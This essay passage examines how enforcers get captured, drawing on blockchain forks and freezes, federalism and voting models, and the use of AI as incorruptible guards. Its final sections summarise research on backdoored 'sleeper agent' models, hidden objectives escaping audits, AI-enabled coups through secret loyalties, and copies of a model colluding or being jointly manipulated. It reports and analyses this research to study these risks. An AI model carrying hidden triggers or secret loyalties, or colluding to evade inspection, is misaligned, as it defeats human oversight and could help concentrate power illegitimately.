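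Of the 27 leading producers, 25 kept working on Hive. On Steem, 19 of the 20 replacements had never produced a block before the takeover. Over the next year Steem missed about 360 more blocks a day than Hive, or a little over 1 per cent of the daily total. Li and colleagues also found that after the takeover, voting power was more widely spread on Hive than on Steem, but less widely than it had been on Steem before.

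| Original chain's name stayed with | Dissenters left as | How the two compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum (July 2016) | Ethereum Classic | A Classic coin cost 3.5% as much in January 2018 and less than 1% at the end of 2024 |
| Bitcoin (August 2017) | Bitcoin Cash | A Cash coin cost less than 1% as much at the end of 2024 |
| Steem (March 2020) | Hive | Hive was worth about three times as much as Steem within weeks |

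Hive's early success shows that people can leave a captured institution together and do better without its name. But many of those who left still owned coins on Steem, which could take 13 weeks to withdraw. In April Steem's new producers froze eight accounts holding $3.2 million. In May they announced they would take about $5 million from 65 accounts. Fortune's *cryptocurrency is coming for social networks* (2020) described the plan as seizing the funds of "hostile holders". An unknown person redirected the coins to the exchange Bittrex and asked it to return them to their owners. Bittrex kept them under review, and some of the owners sued.

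### Freezing stolen coins

On many newer blockchains, validators rather than miners add the blocks. They deposit coins, known as their stake, and can lose some of them if they break the rules. In several recent cases, validators or a small council have frozen stolen money.

| Blockchain | Date of freeze | Amount frozen | Who froze it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui | May 2025 | $162 million | Validators | A vote to recover the money |
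| Gnosis Chain | November 2025 | $9.4 million | Validators | A hard fork to recover the money |
| Arbitrum | April 2026 | $71 million | 9 of 12 council members | Token holders must approve any further move |
| Polygon | October 2026 | $6.5 million | Block producers | A proposal for a hard fork |

On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the thief moved about $61 million to Ethereum before validators could stop it. The validators froze the rest by ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses. A week later, according to Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake had voted to move the frozen money to a shared account so that it could be returned to its owners. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators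 Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared the decision to the fork over The DAO. Unlike that fork, the decision did not lead to a major rival chain.

Gnosis Chain put more pressure on dissenters. It carried out a hard fork on 22 December to recover money from a theft at the exchange Balancer, then warned validators who had not upgraded that they could lose rewards or part of their stake (Barbosa 2025, *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty*). One commentator asked whether the chain would now fork after every theft, and whether developers would become careless if they expected a rescue.

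Arbitrum's security council froze money linked to the Kelp DAO theft after hours of debate and with information from law enforcement, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). Critics objected that a blockchain on which a council can freeze money isn't decentralized. But moving the money again requires a vote by token holders, as Frances (2026) explains in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*.

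On 29 and 30 October 2026, thieves stole coins from the betting site Polymarket and from Binance, and Polygon's block producers blocked the thieves' addresses at the companies' request. One attacker then attempted bribery, offering a fee of about 219,450 coins, roughly $20,000, to anyone who processed a transaction. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) says the attacker reportedly also offered validators cash. The proposed hard fork would remove this temptation by moving the coins to the victims. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL Stolen* says the proposal leaves out some stolen stablecoins because Tether had already frozen them.

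### Who decides which chain wins

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2021) argues in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* that legitimacy is the final resource in these contests. He calls an outcome legitimate if people broadly accept it and help bring it about because each expects the others to do the same. Roughly Daily quotes his remark that a person can find an outcome horrible and still recognize it as legitimate. But if enough people find it horrible, its legitimacy may fade gradually and then disappear suddenly.

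Buterin pointed out that in early 2021 Ethereum was paying its miners about $37.5 million a day, while the Ethereum Foundation's annual budget was $30 million. The miners could not keep this income after most users accepted new rules in 2022 that made mining unnecessary.

Legitimacy also helps explain Steem, where Sun owned the company and controlled the votes but could not make people stay. However, legitimacy can come from several sources, including fairness and continuity, which can conflict. In the dispute over The DAO, supporters of the fork could appeal to fairness and opponents to continuity. Unless someone can tell in advance which source will matter more, people using the theory risk calling the winning chain legitimate after the fact, whichever it is.

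Others see forks as a way for users to police the people who run a blockchain, much like Hurwicz's circle of guards. Miners check each other's blocks, nodes reject blocks that break the rules, and users can refuse to buy the coins of a chain they dislike. Bitcoin in 2017 is the best evidence for this view, because most of the computing power was on the losing side. But many people keep their coins on an exchange and don't run a node, and on Steem, exchanges used customers' coins to vote against what some of those customers wanted.

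A more sceptical view is that a few developers, exchanges and stablecoin issuers decide how a fork turns out. One pool operator settled Bitcoin's split in 2013, Poloniex gave Ethereum Classic a market, and Tether can freeze its tokens without a vote. But many of Bitcoin's largest companies signed the New York Agreement and still failed to double the block size.

The difference between 2013 and 2017 may lie in how much people cared which chain they used. In 2013 almost everyone wanted a single chain and few minded which, so they were ready to follow a large pool. In 2017 many users would rather have split than accept larger blocks. A powerful company can decide the outcome without forcing anyone when people mainly want to agree with each other, but it has much less influence over people who are willing to be in the minority.

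The recent freezes don't help much in choosing between these views, because nearly everyone except the thief wanted the victims to get their money back. A better test would be a dispute in which the large companies wanted one chain and most users wanted the other. Researchers could survey users before the split, or check markets where people bet on the value of each future coin, and record when exchanges and issuers announced their choices. It would count against the sceptical view if users' earlier preferences predicted the winner even when the companies disagreed, and support that view if users changed their minds as soon as the companies had chosen.

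To distinguish legitimacy from guarding by users, researchers would also need to know why people chose a chain. If Buterin's theory of legitimacy is right, people should follow what they expect others to accept, even if they dislike it. If users are acting as guards, some should reject a rule they consider harmful before they know whether others will join them.

### Land and force

Forks work on blockchains because most of what people own there is the record itself. Copying a land register does not copy the land, so enforcing the new register would still require evicting the occupants it leaves out.

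Stablecoins have the same problem on a smaller scale, because only one copy of each token can be backed by the dollar. The issuer decides which copy that is by choosing a chain, and courts can enforce claims against the issuer. But when two groups claim the same territory, each may have its own courts and soldiers.

Leaving is also harder when the institution controls force. Hive's founders did not need Sun's permission or his servers to start again, and the worst his side could do was take the coins they had left behind. If a town tries to replace a corrupt police force, the old officers still have their weapons and know where everyone lives. The townspeople also have to pay for a new force before it can protect them from the old one.

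## Whether the regress favors centralized enforcement

A town that can't escape a corrupt police force may want somebody above the police who can dismiss them. Hobbes would have given that person final authority over everything, but then anyone who bribed or replaced that person would control all the enforcement below. The case for a central enforcer therefore depends on whether a group can make it strong enough to be useful and still keep it honest.

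### Too strong or too weak

A federation of states faces the same choice. If its central government is weak, each state can stop paying for the common defence and leave the others to pay for it. If the central government is strong, it can take the states' money and powers. de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, call these the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism and point out that easing one makes the other worse.

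Working with Weingast, de Figueiredo (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, looked for conditions under which both the centre and the states have reason to keep their bargain. An early draft by de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) contains a simple version. In each round, every state either pays 1 to the centre or shirks. The centre finds out about a shirker with probability q and can fine it f. It then spends x per state on services worth θx to each state, and keeps the rest. The bargain holds under three conditions:

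- A state pays if the expected fine is at least as large as the payment, so qf ≥ 1.
- A state stays in the federation if the services are worth at least what it pays, so θx ≥ 1.
- The centre could keep all the money once, after which every state would leave. Keeping 1 − x per state in every round is worth (1 − x)/(1 − δ), so the centre does better by providing the services if x ≤ δ.

Suppose θ is 2 and δ is 0.8. The centre must then spend between 0.5 and 0.8 per state. At 0.8 each state nets 0.6 a round, and at 0.5 it nets nothing while the centre keeps half the money. Any amount in this range can last, depending on how low spending must fall before the states leave together. They get the best deal if they agree beforehand, for example in a constitution, to leave whenever spending falls below 0.8. Without an agreement, each state may accept 0.5 because it expects the others to.

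The draft also shows when states can cooperate without a centre if they all stop contributing once any state shirks. With n states, this requires δ ≥ (n − θ)/[θ(n − 1)]. For five states and θ = 2, δ must be at least 0.375, whereas keeping a centre honest requires at least 0.5. The threshold without a centre is lower for a group of any size. So if everyone can see who contributes, a group patient enough to keep this centre honest could also cooperate without it. The centre is useful when shirking is hard to see, when it provides services more efficiently than the states could, or when it is more patient than they are. Unlike this centre, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's guard never held the producers' money, and he could help an impatient group even without these advantages.

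### The price of a stronger centre

A centre with a large army can defend the states better, but it can also make them lose more by leaving. In the draft's fuller model, a state that leaves loses c, which the centre collects. The prospect of this loss makes states tolerate worse treatment. The centre also has less to fear from a mass departure, so it takes a larger share to keep it honest. θ stays at 2 and δ at 0.8 throughout the table.

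| Cost of leaving (c) | Least spending a state will tolerate | Most the centre will spend | A state's net gain from the best deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.04 |

States that foresaw the last row would refuse to join, but they might accept if the stronger centre also raised θ to 3, because the best deal would then net them 0.44. States that design their own federation weigh these effects against each other. A centre that designs the federation makes leaving as hard as it can, up to the point where the state that would find it hardest to leave would refuse to join. In either case, the centre takes the most from the states that would find it hardest to leave.

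### Rules that vote themselves out

The states also have to protect the limits they set, which a later vote might remove. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if voters using it would not replace it. If a change needs s votes, the rule is self-stable when no alternative rule has the support of s or more voters.

In one of their examples, six of ten voters favour almost any proposed change and the other four oppose almost any. Each voter wants the rule that most often gives her the result she prefers. If exactly four people support a proposal, they almost certainly come from the group of six, so a member of that group has about a two-thirds chance of being one of them. If only three support it, her chance is just under half, so she wants four votes to be enough. By similar reasoning, the other four voters want to require eight votes.

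Suppose the ten start with majority rule, which requires six votes:

1. The six who like change vote to lower the requirement to four.
2. Four votes can now change anything, including the requirement itself, so the four cautious voters raise it to eight.
3. The six would like to lower it again but can't find two more votes, so it stays at eight.

The majority tried to increase its power and lost it. In another example, with five voters, no rule is self-stable. Three voters lower the requirement from three votes to two, and the other two then use the new rule to raise it back to three. This cycle can repeat forever.

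A common remedy is to make the voting rule harder to change than ordinary laws. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is always safe if changing it requires unanimity. A two-thirds requirement may not be enough. In a group of 16, for example, 11 voters who like change can lower the threshold below a majority. California had the opposite arrangement for school bonds, which needed two-thirds of the vote under a rule that a simple majority could change. In 2000, 53.4 per cent of voters approved lowering the requirement to 55 per cent.

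Making rules hard to change also protects bad ones. A unanimity requirement, for example, benefits a central enforcer that has captured its own amendment process.

### Where changing rules end up

Barbera and Jackson assume that every vote counts equally. Without this assumption, voters can end up under one-person rule, as in Gafni's model. They can't vote to end it, because the ruler always gets her way and would gain nothing from any alternative.

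Control by two people who must agree before anything changes is also stable, provided neither votes for a change that leaves her no better off. When they agree, they already get the result they want. A different rule could help one of them only where they disagree, and at the other's expense, so they will never both support it.

Gafni also calculated how large a stable group can be when its members care about good decisions and each judges correctly 60 per cent of the time. If members put a weight of 60 per cent on their share of the spoils and 40 on good decisions, a committee of 217 is stable. One-person rule and rule by a very small group are also stable, and which of these voters end up with depends on where they start. When the weight on spoils rises to 90 per cent, the large committee is no longer stable. An enforcer that controls a lot of wealth is therefore more likely to end up controlled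 by a few people than one that mostly gives judgments.

### Fear of the next step

The drift to one-person rule depends on voters who don't look ahead. If three of the five neighbours excluded the other two, and each of the three was equally likely to become the sole ruler, each would have a one-in-three chance of always getting her way and would otherwise get it half the time. That averages 67 per cent, slightly less than the 69 per cent she gets under majority rule with all five, so three neighbours who foresaw this should keep majority rule. Gafni leaves a general treatment of voters who plan ahead to future work.

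In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin found that foresight also blocks good reforms. People reject a change that would benefit them because of the further changes it would make possible. For example, a king might earn 10 a year ruling alone and 12 if he shared power with a parliament, because investors would trust the country more. But if parliament could then reduce him to a figurehead with an income of 5, he would refuse to share power.

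A police chief may resist an outside auditor for the same reason, even if the auditor's first recommendations would help him. Reform would be easier if someone could guarantee that it would stop there, but no one can enforce that guarantee for a ruler with nobody above him. Centralized enforcement can therefore be hard to correct even when its head would gain from a limited correction.

### One enforcer or five

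Suppose, for illustration, that a single enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of capture in each period. The chance that it avoids capture for 100 periods is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent.

If five enforcers decide by majority, an attacker has to capture three of them. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured in any period, the chance that at least three are captured in the same period is 0.86 per cent. Five enforcers are much safer than one, but the chance that a majority is captured at least once in 100 periods is still 58 per cent.

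The enforcers may not be independent either, since they may have the same paymaster or rely on the same records. If a shared cause captures all five in 2 per cent of periods, the risk per period rises to 2.8 per cent and the risk over 100 periods to 94 per cent. More than two-thirds of the risk per period then comes from the shared cause, and adding more enforcers of the same kind would not reduce that part.

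A defender of centralization can reply that one enforcer would be easier to protect, because a group could spend its whole budget on paying one office well and watching it closely. If this reduced the risk of capture to below 2.8 per cent per period, one enforcer would be safer than five with the shared cause. Dividing the budget might also leave each of the five more exposed. If each had a 20 per cent chance of capture per period, the risk that at least three would be captured in the same period would be 5.8 per cent, even without a shared cause. But Becker and Stigler's reasoning implies that an office that controls everything is worth a larger bribe.

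### Permanent and reversible capture

The 0.86 per cent figure also assumes that someone replaces every captured enforcer before the next period. Without replacements, captured enforcers accumulate. The table shows the average time until three of the five are captured at the same time, leaving out the shared cause.

| What happens to a captured enforcer while most are still honest | Average time until three are captured |
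|---|---|
| The others replace it before the next period | 117 periods |
| The others have a 50% chance of replacing it each period | 37 periods |
| It stays captured | 8 periods |

On average, a single enforcer lasts 10 periods, and a group of five whose members are never replaced falls sooner. The group is less likely than the single enforcer to have fallen during the first six periods, but more likely from the seventh onwards. Having several enforcers helps in the long run only if the honest ones can find the captured ones and remove them in time.

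Once three have fallen, they can block further replacements, and only outsiders can restore the institution. If outsiders can't restore it, even a small risk in each period eventually becomes close to a certainty. For example, a risk of 0.86 per cent per period compounds to 99.98 per cent over 1,000 periods.

If outsiders can restore a captured enforcer, the relevant measure is the share of time it spends captured. Suppose restoring it takes 10 periods on average. The single enforcer is then captured half of the time. A majority of the five is captured about 8 per cent of the time, if the honest ones promptly replace captured colleagues while they still hold a majority. Elections and appeals to another court can make capture reversible, so a central enforcer that voters can dismiss might be safer than five that nobody can. Hobbes's sovereign has no colleagues who can remove him, and his subjects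 have no regular way to replace him.

### The cost of deadlock

Several enforcers may also fail to act when they should. In the next table, each enforcer again has a 10 per cent chance of capture, and each honest enforcer has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognizing a real offence. Captured enforcers can punish an innocent person if they have enough votes, and they can protect an offender if too few of the others vote to punish.

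| Votes needed to punish | Chance that honest enforcers punish a real offence | Chance that captured ones can punish at will | Chance that captured ones can block punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does better than a single enforcer in every column, so sharing power does not always lead to deadlock. Deadlock becomes a problem when each enforcer has a veto. Requiring unanimity almost rules out abuse, but it also lets an offender avoid punishment by bribing just one of the five enforcers. A group that fears persecution may accept that risk, but one that fears unpunished theft should not.

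The table leaves out delay, and delay strengthens the case for a single enforcer in emergencies. Five people need time to meet and look at the evidence, and a thief can move stolen cryptocurrency within minutes. But the power to freeze money for a week is much less dangerous than the power to keep it. A group can let one official freeze money and require a majority to keep it, as Arbitrum did with its council and token holders.

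Deadlock can also push people to ignore the rules. Gafni cites the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, as an example of a unanimity rule that people abandoned because it stopped them from acting. Amending the Articles required the consent of all 13 states, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat an import tax that would have given Congress its own income. The delegates who wrote the present constitution had it take effect once nine states ratified it, although under the Articles any single state could have blocked it.

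## What advanced AI would change about guarding the guardians

Human enforcers die, change their minds and take bribes, so any institution that relies on them carries some risk of capture. Some writers on the long-term future think advanced AI could reduce this risk to near zero. If they are right, a group could end the regress of guards who need guards of their own by building one that nobody needs to watch. Nobody has built such a guard, so the support for this view is mostly argument, with scattered evidence from existing AI systems.

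### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined digital minds that compete freely and copy themselves. Play and idle conversation use resources, so minds that give them up can make more copies. For example, if half of all minds take time off and their numbers therefore grow 1 per cent a year more slowly than the rest, they will make up less than 1 per cent of the total after 500 years. In Bostrom's bleakest version, minds replace parts of themselves with specialized programs that need fewer resources, until none of the minds is conscious.

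He argued that only a singleton could prevent this, for instance by taxing minds that had given up what people value and subsidizing those that had kept it. A smaller group that tried the same would fall behind competitors outside its control.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a moral code whose followers favour each other so strongly that everyone else has a reason to join. A singleton therefore doesn't have to be Hobbes's sovereign. It could also be a group of enforcers who guard each other, as long as together they could defeat any challenge. If Bostrom's argument works, it shows that the world needs close coordination at the top, but not that a single office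 must provide it.

Bostrom also gave the main objection. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. None of these corrections would work on a bad singleton, because there would be no independent societies outside it. He suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

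### An institution that could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe in *AGI and Lock-in* how an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but leave open whether anyone will build it.

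The institution first has to preserve its founders' goals. Lawyers disagree about how an old constitution applies to a new technology because the people who wrote it left only a text. An AGI could discuss a huge number of hypothetical cases with the founders, and centuries later someone could start a fresh copy of it and ask about a real case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which builds on this work, the philosopher William MacAskill compares the method to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US constitution.

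Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly. Suppose a particular bit in each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks. A computer that compares three copies and keeps the majority's version gets that bit wrong about once in 3,400 checks, or about once in three million with seven copies. Long calculations need more redundancy, but going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the redundancy needed per step. Keeping copies far apart protects against earthquakes and fires.

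The institution then puts AI systems that share its goals in every post it depends on. People enforce rules partly for pay and status, but an AI enforcer that cared only about enforcing the rule would have no reason to take a bribe.

Even so, the systems have to keep learning about the world, and their values might drift as they do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to an earlier, well-tested state. Copies with less experience could supervise those with more. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers. The final check on the systems would then be a stored original instead of a higher official.

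The institution could also test its enforcers far more thoroughly than Rahman's employer could test a monitor, by running copies of them through thousands of simulated crises. But a disloyal system might behave well until it saw a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the two very large prime numbers that multiply to give a particular number. Multiplying two such primes is easy, but working them out from the result can be practically impossible. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it meets such an input, and examine its internal calculations for signs of disloyalty.

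Finally, the institution needs to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power and can build as many loyal systems as it needs. It could then assign an AI observer to every person, although they doubt that it would need to. They estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person continuously for a year would cost about $88,000. Past price falls have ranged from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between about $300 and $15,000.

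| Step | Problem with human guards | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Store the founders' goals in a mind | They die, and their successors reinterpret the rules | That the stored mind would judge unfamiliar cases as the founders would have wanted |
| Fill every post with loyal AI systems | They can gain from taking bribes | That developers can reliably give an AGI the intended goals |
| Reset, test and supervise the systems | They drift | That the tests would catch every kind of drift |
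| Keep overwhelming power | Rivals attack them or lure away their members | That anyone could gain such power, and would use it well |

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about loyalty and drift. They point out that the institution's builders would face a relatively easy version of the problem of giving AI the right goals. Human-level systems would be enough, and since the institution could ban rival systems, its own could be slow and expensive. But the institution might stop its systems, and perhaps everyone else, from studying philosophical questions that could change their values, which would preserve its founders' mistakes along with their goals.

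### Guarding the builders

If an AI enforcer can't be bribed, an offender can try to bribe the people who build it. They choose its goals, run the first tests and decide which copy counts as the original. An AI built to enforce the neighbours' rules would turn down the free rider's money, but a programmer might take it and secretly add an exception for her. The problem of guarding the guardians then applies to the builders, who are human and whose work might last for millions of years.

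An offender might also offer the AI itself a deal. A smuggler could promise to expose ten other smugglers if the system let him go. A system whose only goal was to catch as many smugglers as possible would accept. Human prosecutors sometimes make such deals, so the founders would have to decide in advance which ones to allow.

Experiments on existing systems offer some evidence on whether inspectors could find a hidden exception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model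 but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Both experiments used models much weaker than an AGI, and none of them was trying to defeat its inspectors as a capable disloyal system might.

### Coups with fewer people

Even a tyrant depends on guards and officials who could stop obeying him, as Hume and Hampton pointed out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer needs people who might refuse an illegal order.

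Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey him rather than the law. The head of an AI company, or someone else with access, could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the systems they help to build. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI systems that are best at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The researchers recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

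These safeguards can be captured too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise the AI companies, but stressed that this was only a cynical possibility. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy wrote that anyone attempting such a coup would probably also make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to take power. The plotter has to give his AI systems control of weapons and remove the people who could stop those systems, and he may be wrong about whom they obey.

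*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that rival companies will soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, and that freely available models eventually will too. As these abilities spread, it will take fewer people to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. This complicates the advice to share capabilities, since a tool that many institutions hold is easier to steal or misuse. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A group that shuts down a power grid still has to get people or machines to obey it afterwards, and its opponents may have similar AI.

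### When capture becomes permanent

Suppose the founders of an AI-enforced institution have a 20 per cent chance of leaving it in the wrong hands, and that nobody can change it afterwards. On average, it would spend less time captured than the single human enforcer in the earlier example, who was captured half the time. But people under a captured AI system would have no chance to recover, which people under the human enforcer always had. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends mainly on how likely the founding is to go well, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

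MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove several things that have ended bad governments. A ruler could live indefinitely as a digital copy, or fill the army with copies of himself. He could also design new citizens who approve of him, whom he would not need to watch. MacAskill guesses that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, and that most of that third will come from things other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

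The historical evidence is mixed on how much political change depends on rulers dying. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways first. Longer lives would therefore matter most if dictators also had loyal AI soldiers, who would make them less likely to lose power in those other ways.

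Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could be stable against everything except changes its founders approve of, such as the result of a vote. AI would be used only to protect the institution's means of correcting itself. In Gafni's model, voters can gradually give all power to one person. The AI could refuse to carry out any vote that took away other people's votes. The founders would still have to define a fair vote well enough to cover methods of persuasion that nobody has invented yet.

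### The costs of limiting competition

Joe Carlsmith suspects that good values are sometimes a disadvantage in competition, but he finds the idea of limiting competition frightening. He warns that people who call for more control usually imagine an ideal version of it and may get a totalitarian or incompetent one. The controlling institution could also keep newcomers out, as a guild does. He is not sure that limiting competition is even possible, because selection also acts on ideas, on firms and on groups within the controlling institution, and an enforcer that stopped all of this might also stop learning and discovery.

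Carlsmith thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that the best futures would need a good deal of control, at least over agents that want only to grow. He does question how bad such a world would be, because even those agents would have to solve problems and build spaceships, so they might be intelligent and perhaps conscious.

Robin Hanson is more worried about the controllers. In his account, early humans created norms to suppress violent competition within the group, but selection then favoured people who pretended to serve the group while conspiring with their allies. He also thinks weak competition among modern cultures has let their values drift in ways that make societies less able to survive. If so, a world government set up to protect today's values would protect the results of this drift. Hanson would rather combine what people most want to keep,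 such as open inquiry, with whatever helps a society survive, which he thinks means letting capitalism run most things. Otherwise, he fears, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, may replace the present civilization.

Hanson's objection is stronger against an institution that preserves a particular set of values than against one that protects people's ability to change their minds. His remedy also depends on luck, as he admits, because competition preserves whatever helps a society survive, whether or not it is good. In Bostrom's scenario, the minds that survive have nothing left that people value.

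### Why copies are poor guards for each other

If a single AI enforcer is too dangerous, a group could use several. Five copies of the same model would protect against a broken computer, but all five would have the same hidden flaws. They could also collude easily. Each guard in Hurwicz's circle has to guess whether the others will join a theft, but a copy can often predict what the other copies will do from what it would do in their place.

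An attacker with his own copy of the enforcers' model could also practise in private. Suppose each misleading argument has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading the model to let an offender go. If he tried 5,000 of them, he would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one that works, and he could then use it on all five enforcers at once. Human judges can also make the same mistake as one another, but nobody can practise on an exact copy of a judge.

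If the five models came from different makers and their weaknesses were unrelated, a given argument would have about a one in 100 million chance of fooling three of them, and 5,000 attempts would have about a one in 20,000 chance of success. These odds hold only if all five models see the same argument. An attacker who had copies of all five and could send each a different argument would almost certainly succeed. To prevent this, a group could require all the enforcers to judge from the same record. It could also keep the models secret, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check them for hidden loyalties.

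Current AI systems from different companies are not independent. Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, because the models chose from a short list of answers. But the more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Models did, however, differ widely in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on choosing a community with sanctions, so switching to another company's model can at least change how an AI system treats rule-breakers.

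It matters both who built the models and who gives them orders. The next table shows how five AI enforcers that decide by majority could still fail together.

| Who built them | Who controls them | What could capture a majority at once |
|---|---|---|
| One maker | One owner | The maker, the owner or a flaw in the model |
| One maker | Five owners | The maker or a flaw in the model |
| Five makers | One owner | The owner, or a flaw that several models share |
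| Five makers | Five owners | An agreement among three owners, or a flaw that several models share |

An international project to build AGI could fall in the second row, with several governments sharing control of one model. Forethought's January 2026 series on such projects includes an essay on AGI and world government. Joint control would stop one government from giving all the orders, but the governments would also have to make sure nobody on the project had given the model a secret loyalty.

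### Rivals who inspect each other

Rivals could instead keep their own AI systems and inspect each other's. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build it into every AI system and robot that their armies and police use. Each would need to verify that the other had done so. He thinks this could become possible as researchers learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the model they examined was the one in use, and that the other side had no secret army running on a different one.

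Each inspector in this arrangement works for a country that would suffer if the other cheated. Like the farmer waiting for her turn at the water, that country has a reason to watch closely and refuse a small bribe. But two powerful countries could also use a treaty to divide the world between them. The two guards would then be cooperating, and smaller countries would have no way to inspect either.

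MacAskill notes that such treaties need not last forever. A treaty that expires after 30 years gives people a chance to correct its mistakes. A known end date would make human inspectors easier to bribe, but an AI system whose only goal was to enforce the treaty would have as much reason to do so on the last day as on the first. If developers can build such systems, countries could make firm but temporary commitments.
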